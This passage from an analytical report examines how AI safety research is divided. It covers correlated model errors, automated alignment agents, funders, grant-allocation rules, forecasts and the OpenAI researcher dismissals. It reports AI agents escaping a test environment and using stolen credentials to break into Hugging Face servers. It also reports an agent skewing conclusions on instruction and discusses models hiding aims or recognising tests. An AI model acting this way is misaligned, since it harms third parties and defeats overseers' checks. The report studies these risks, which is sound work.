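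Shared errors also affect forecasting, which existential risk researchers often have to rely on. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three leading companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, but on different questions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a researcher who asked all three models for the chance of a catastrophe would learn little more than by asking one.

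### AI and the range of research

If scientists use similar AI tools, they may come to study similar things. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, and led to 22 per cent less engagement between scientists in later work. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI draws researchers to subjects with plenty of data. This is worrying for existential risk, where data are scarce. But most of the evidence predates modern language models, and papers that share any method might look somewhat clustered.

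Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested language models more directly. They generated 219,655 research ideas with five research systems and five models, starting each idea from a handful of published papers. They asked for novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before". The ideas were still 7.5 per cent less spread out than human papers in the same areas, and closer to the starting papers than the human work that later built on those papers was. Mixing ideas from different models did not bring the spread up to the human level. Tang and Yang measured spread by comparing texts with software, so part of the difference may reflect a uniform writing style.

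AI agents did better when the question was fixed and they had to choose how to analyse it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two agents data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times. OpenAI's Codex matched the human teams' range of methods, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex.

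Despite that variety, instructions could still bias the conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs whose conclusions supported it rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although the estimates barely changed. A wide range of analyses is of little use if the person or system summarising them can pick the convenient ones.

### Whether automated safety research adds approaches

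Developers have begun using AI agents for alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and received scores from standard tests.

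The best methods reduced all ten problems and worked on tests the agents had not seen. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The agents achieved this with little variety in their methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer some answers over others. In both cases the agents followed the dominant approach in the literature. Teams that explored more widely did not make more progress, and giving the five agents different human ideas to start from did not help.

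This counts against the view that every safety problem needs many approaches. These problems had quick trials and clear scores, so agents could start with a familiar approach and switch if another worked better, as they did on two of the ten. Variety in the tests did matter, however, because the agents' methods did not generalise when they tried to improve their score on only one test.

The agents could also be more original when the researchers required it. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that had to keep proposing methods until an AI judge rated one novel enough. The winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In open-ended behavioural tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

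Shared scores can make agents converge in other kinds of research too. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents that saw the same leaderboard began with different designs and drifted towards the same one, much like the scientists in Zollman's complete network. With built-in "diversity budgets", they explored widely again. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an automated research system settles on a few kinds of change because they reliably raise its score, even when they don't improve the underlying system.

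So far, automated safety research has mostly refined one familiar approach to each problem. That may be enough for problems that have a trustworthy test. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to problems without one. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated research could be dangerous where people judge the work poorly and miss its errors.

Replacing the human judges with AI would not necessarily help, because the AI judge might share the researcher's errors. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran both the research agents and the monitor that approved their code. The separate tests limited the harm a shared error could do, but there may be no such test for whether a highly capable system is hiding its aims. If the agents and their reviewer both thought a faulty method was sound, the shared forum could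 spread it to the whole team.

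## How to divide AI safety research

People still decide what most AI safety researchers work on, mainly by paying salaries and awarding grants. No single body planned this division of labour, and nobody knows exactly what it is. The available counts suggest that most published work belongs to three families of approaches and one funder supplies more than half of the charitable money.

### What researchers work on

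The most detailed count is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by the research group Arb that sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into research agendas. The division below adds up the outputs listed under each agenda.

| Family of approaches | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a model's behaviour without looking inside it | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | 202 | 26% |
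| Evaluations of what models can do and tend to do | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AI systems, and whose values they should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe by construction | 13 | 2% |

The techniques that Dung and Mai compared vary just as much. Debate has six outputs, weak-to-strong generalisation has four and Scientist AI has two.

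Outputs are a poor guide to effort, though. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by training it on judgements of its answers. Most of them work at AI companies, and the review lists only 18 outputs for them. It lists 44 for sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into simpler features. The whole technical field had roughly 600 people in 2025 if one counts only the staff of organisations and teams devoted to safety, so any measure of effort depends heavily on whether company training teams are counted as part of the field.

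The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They left out work on policy and misuse, and they admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". Their headcounts are very rough. For example, the website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, puts weak-to-strong generalisation at between 2 and 20 full-time researchers. One reader complained that the entry on neglected approaches listed publications whose titles did not exist. This is a small error in a large survey, but mistakes about neglected work are probably the hardest to catch, because few readers know it well.

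### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the newest figures for grantmakers, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m |
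| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32m | About $138m |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another.

The field's funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026. That fund uses its own evaluators, so it still provides a second source of judgement even where the money comes from the same donor.

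It is harder to find out which approaches the money supports. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), 68 per cent of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy recorded in technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million, so the 68 per cent figure may cover only a sixth of the total. That figure is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

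The table leaves out companies and governments. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but a rough calculation shows the amount could be large. If employers spend $500,000 a year (an invented figure) on each of the 500 people working on iterative alignment, that approach alone costs $250 million a year. All the listed charities except Coefficient Giving together gave about $157 million in 2025. Government programmes that fund outside researchers look smaller. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

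### Four proposals for dividing the work

One proposal is to agree on a list of priorities. In 2025 more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments contributed to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They divided technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. They also looked for topics where rival companies and countries would benefit from sharing results. A list like this can reveal gaps and help researchers compare findings. But the Singapore list covers most of the field and sets no budgets, so a funder with one grant would still have to choose among topics.

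The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried a broad call for proposals instead. Its Alignment Project invited people from fields such as cryptography, economics, cognitive science and the theory of computation to work on alignment. The pooled fund has over £27 million, according to Manifund, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A broad call increases diversity of practice more directly, because a cryptographer brings methods that few machine learning researchers know. But the fund can support only the ideas that people submit, and some newcomers will need time to learn the problem.

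Other funders look for neglected work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The Corrigibility Research Fund had awarded about $207,000 in grants and prizes by the end of September 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is more than 700 times that total.

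That comparison doesn't prove that corrigibility deserves more. An approach can be small because experts have good reasons to think it won't work, and a single agenda may have one person working on it or fifty. Funders can test unpopular ideas by letting many people make small grants on their own judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to do this. A good idea then needs support from only one of them, and most theoretical work on corrigibility can do little harm if it fails.

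The last proposal is a single large public programme. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate committee that the world might need something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Such a laboratory could buy computing power that no university can afford, and it would not need to sell AI products. Its director could also move people quickly between approaches, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. But nobody has a test comparable to Oppenheimer's test of the bomb that would show whether a future AI system will stay safe when it becomes far more capable than people, so a director who chose the wrong approach might not find out in time.

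A public laboratory makes most sense for work that needs expensive equipment, while a broad call for proposals is better suited to finding new methods. Governments could fund both. The case against any single programme is stronger if it is the only one they fund.

### Whether AI safety means existential safety

All these proposals depend on what counts as AI safety research. Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that the field is much wider than existential risk. They reviewed several hundred papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found much work on practical problems with current systems, such as making models robust against deliberately misleading inputs.

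Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three drawbacks in tying AI safety to existential risk. It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think the field deals only with extreme scenarios, and make people who doubt those scenarios resist useful safety measures. The two researchers want a pluralistic definition that includes people with different motives and methods.

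Their review supports the claim that many people already do safety work without thinking about extinction. It is weaker evidence about how the whole field divides its effort, because a search of mostly peer-reviewed papers will miss much of the writing on existential risk.

One reply is that preventing extreme harm needs different standards of evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) points out that mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to rule out rare, disastrous failures. A method that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests 99.9 per cent of the time may be excellent for most purposes but useless against a system that waits for the one occasion when it can do serious damage.

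Another reply is that charities may do more good by paying for work on dangers that have not yet appeared, because companies already have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy their customers. Coefficient Giving takes roughly this view. In its call for new AI safety organisations, it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

These replies justify separate budgets but not separate fields. An engineer who works on medical software may know a method of testing for rare failures that is new to alignment researchers, whatever the engineer thinks about extinction. A funder can judge proposals by whether they would reduce catastrophic risk without asking whether the applicants worry about it.

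### A rule for the next grant

Kitcher asked how much one more chemist would add to each method's chance of success. A safety funder needs a slightly different rule, which is to fund the approach where one more researcher would most reduce the chance that every approach fails.

Suppose that training with human feedback leaves 10 per cent of a model's dangerous behaviours in place (all the numbers here are invented). A funder can pay a team to add one of two techniques. AI feedback misses 15 per cent of all dangerous behaviours, but 80 per cent of those that human feedback missed. A detector that reads the model's internal activity misses 40 per cent of dangerous behaviours, whether or not human feedback missed them.

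| What the grant adds | Misses overall | Misses among those human feedback missed | Dangerous behaviours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 10% |
| AI feedback | 15% | 80% | 8% |
| Detector | 40% | 40% | 4% |

The detector deserves the grant, although it is much the weaker technique.

Now suppose the detector exists and the funder has a second grant. A team could improve the detector so that it misses 35 per cent instead of 40, which would leave 3.5 per cent of dangerous behaviours. Or it could improve human feedback so that it misses 7 per cent instead of 10, which would leave 2.8 per cent. This time the money should go to human feedback, the stronger technique. When two techniques fail independently, the better grant is the one that cuts a failure rate by the larger *proportion*. Improving human feedback cuts its failure rate by three-tenths, compared with one-eighth for the detector.

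If neither technique can detect most of what is left, the funder should look for a third.

Nobody knows these numbers, least of all the 80 per cent, but the funder only needs to know whether AI feedback misses more than 40 per cent of what human feedback has missed. A small experiment might be enough to tell, and if it does miss more than that, the detector is the better choice. In Yang's tests, for example, a second AI judge from the same company missed about half of what the first had missed, while the rule filter missed only about an eighth.

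The rule has limits. It assumes that developers can use the techniques together and that one success is enough. Some research also has a different purpose, such as discovering new ways for AI systems to go wrong, and nobody can use the rule to value that work until somebody knows what the existing techniques miss. Researchers also aren't interchangeable, since a specialist in training methods may need a year to become useful at interpretability.

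### What short forecasts imply

Many people in the field now expect to have little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has moved its forecasts earlier throughout 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's next update moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

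The change in November was much larger. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group reported that all the update's authors thought that AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

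Slow research is less valuable if AI is forecast to overtake the experts soon. In the earlier example, the detector removed six percentage points of dangerous behaviours and AI feedback removed two. Suppose AI feedback is ready now, but the detector won't be ready until the start of 2028 and will be useless if AI has overtaken the experts by then. On the AI Futures Project's figures, the detector has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being ready in time, so it is worth between 2.1 and 3.9 points on average. That is still more than AI feedback's two points, though only just at the low end. If the detector took until 2030 and had a 20 per cent chance of being ready in time, it would be worth 1.2 points and AI feedback would be the better choice.

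A short timeline also makes a shared error harder to correct. With ten years left, a field could put most of its people on one approach, discover after three years that it rested on a false assumption, and change course. With one year left, it probably couldn't. This is a reason to run several quick approaches at once that depend on different assumptions. Short timelines are therefore a stronger argument against slow projects than against variety.

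Automated researchers might change this calculation by finishing slow research programmes quickly. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly followed the existing literature, so paying a few people now to write down the foundations of neglected agendas might give later agents more to choose from. However, giving Chen and colleagues' agents varied human ideas did not help.

It would also be a mistake for every funder to plan around the same forecast. The AI Futures Project is a small group, and a forecast that can shift by a year or more in a few months could shift back. If all funders cancelled their long programmes in November 2026 and the forecast proved wrong, nobody would have the results those programmes would have produced by 2032. Coefficient Giving sensibly has one team plan for transformative AI within the next few years while its other AI teams hedge across different dates.

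Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the organisation approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, tells applicants that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. When time is short, waiting for a committee can do more harm than a bad grant. But if a few people with similar views approve most of the money, the field loses some of the independent judgement that might have caught a mistake they share.

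### Independence inside companies

Company researchers can study the most capable models before anyone else, so they may be the first to notice a new danger. But they depend on their employer for access, salary and permission to speak. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether these researchers are free to do their work.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a colleague on the safety team.

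OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company did not disclose the specific reasons.

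Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a very different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The three researchers denied leaking information about a new model design to the press and said they had never knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak separately reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

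Wang's case was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she said she had asked the company to remove that access when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, she still had access, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported this to the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can describe only what they saw and were told. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, some of which could help an attacker, but it can still enforce its rules in a way that scares people out of useful conversations. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing some of the relevant policies during the investigation, which would have made honest mistakes more likely.

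Fear of dismissal matters because it can silence many people at once. Suppose five employees notice a flaw in a safety test, and each has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it outside their team. At least one of them will report it about 97 per cent of the time. If a dismissal cuts each person's chance to 20 per cent, that figure falls to about 67 per cent. Korbak and colleagues worry about this effect and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be worth doing even if every dismissal was justified.

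They also ask OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. These evaluators would work for other employers, so they would have less to lose by reporting a problem, but they would still depend on OpenAI for access. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has proposed a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they may share the assumptions of the company they inspect.

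Funders can also have conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become the second-largest funder in the field in 2026. A researcher whose findings could lower the company's value might reasonably prefer another funder. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid such conflicts by giving away its stakes in the for-profit AI companies it invests in, and Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their staff. These policies don't guarantee good judgement, but they remove one reason why several institutions might miss the same fault.

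### Replication by several teams

Independent institutions help only if they check one another's claims. Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, coded ten alignment papers for a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations in some detail.

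Navaie coded only ten papers, and did so alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for independent checking runs from 0 to about 28 per cent, so the practice could still occur in a quarter of the field's papers. The measure may also miss some checking, because a paper cannot cite a replication that another team carries out later. Navaie plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

Navaie proposes a code with eight principles. Researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, match their claims to their evidence, and keep a running list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one "independent, hostile replication", in which another team tries to show that the result is wrong. The code is meant to make claims easy to check and does not certify that any AI system is safe.

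The requirements grow with the stakes. Someone exploring a new idea would mainly have to label conjectures and disclose conflicts of interest. A company that used a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow the whole code, unless it documented a reason to withhold dangerous information. It could share sensitive material with approved outside teams instead of publishing it. Navaie also suggests picking some claims by lottery for others to check, so that researchers could not predict which ones.

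This seems a sensible way to divide the burden. If every exploratory paper had to be replicated by a second team, a small field would spend much of its time on ideas that nobody intended to use. Replication matters far more when a company is about to rely on a claim. Outside teams may still lack the computing power or access to repeat a company's experiment. Replication also earns researchers little credit, so funders would have to pay for it directly.

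A more important gap in the code is that its standard for independent verification accepts a replication by a separate team without requiring a different method. Separate teams can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. If both teams use the same behavioural test, a model that has learned to recognise that test will pass both times. When a claim could decide whether a company releases a dangerous model, at least one team should therefore test it with a different method.
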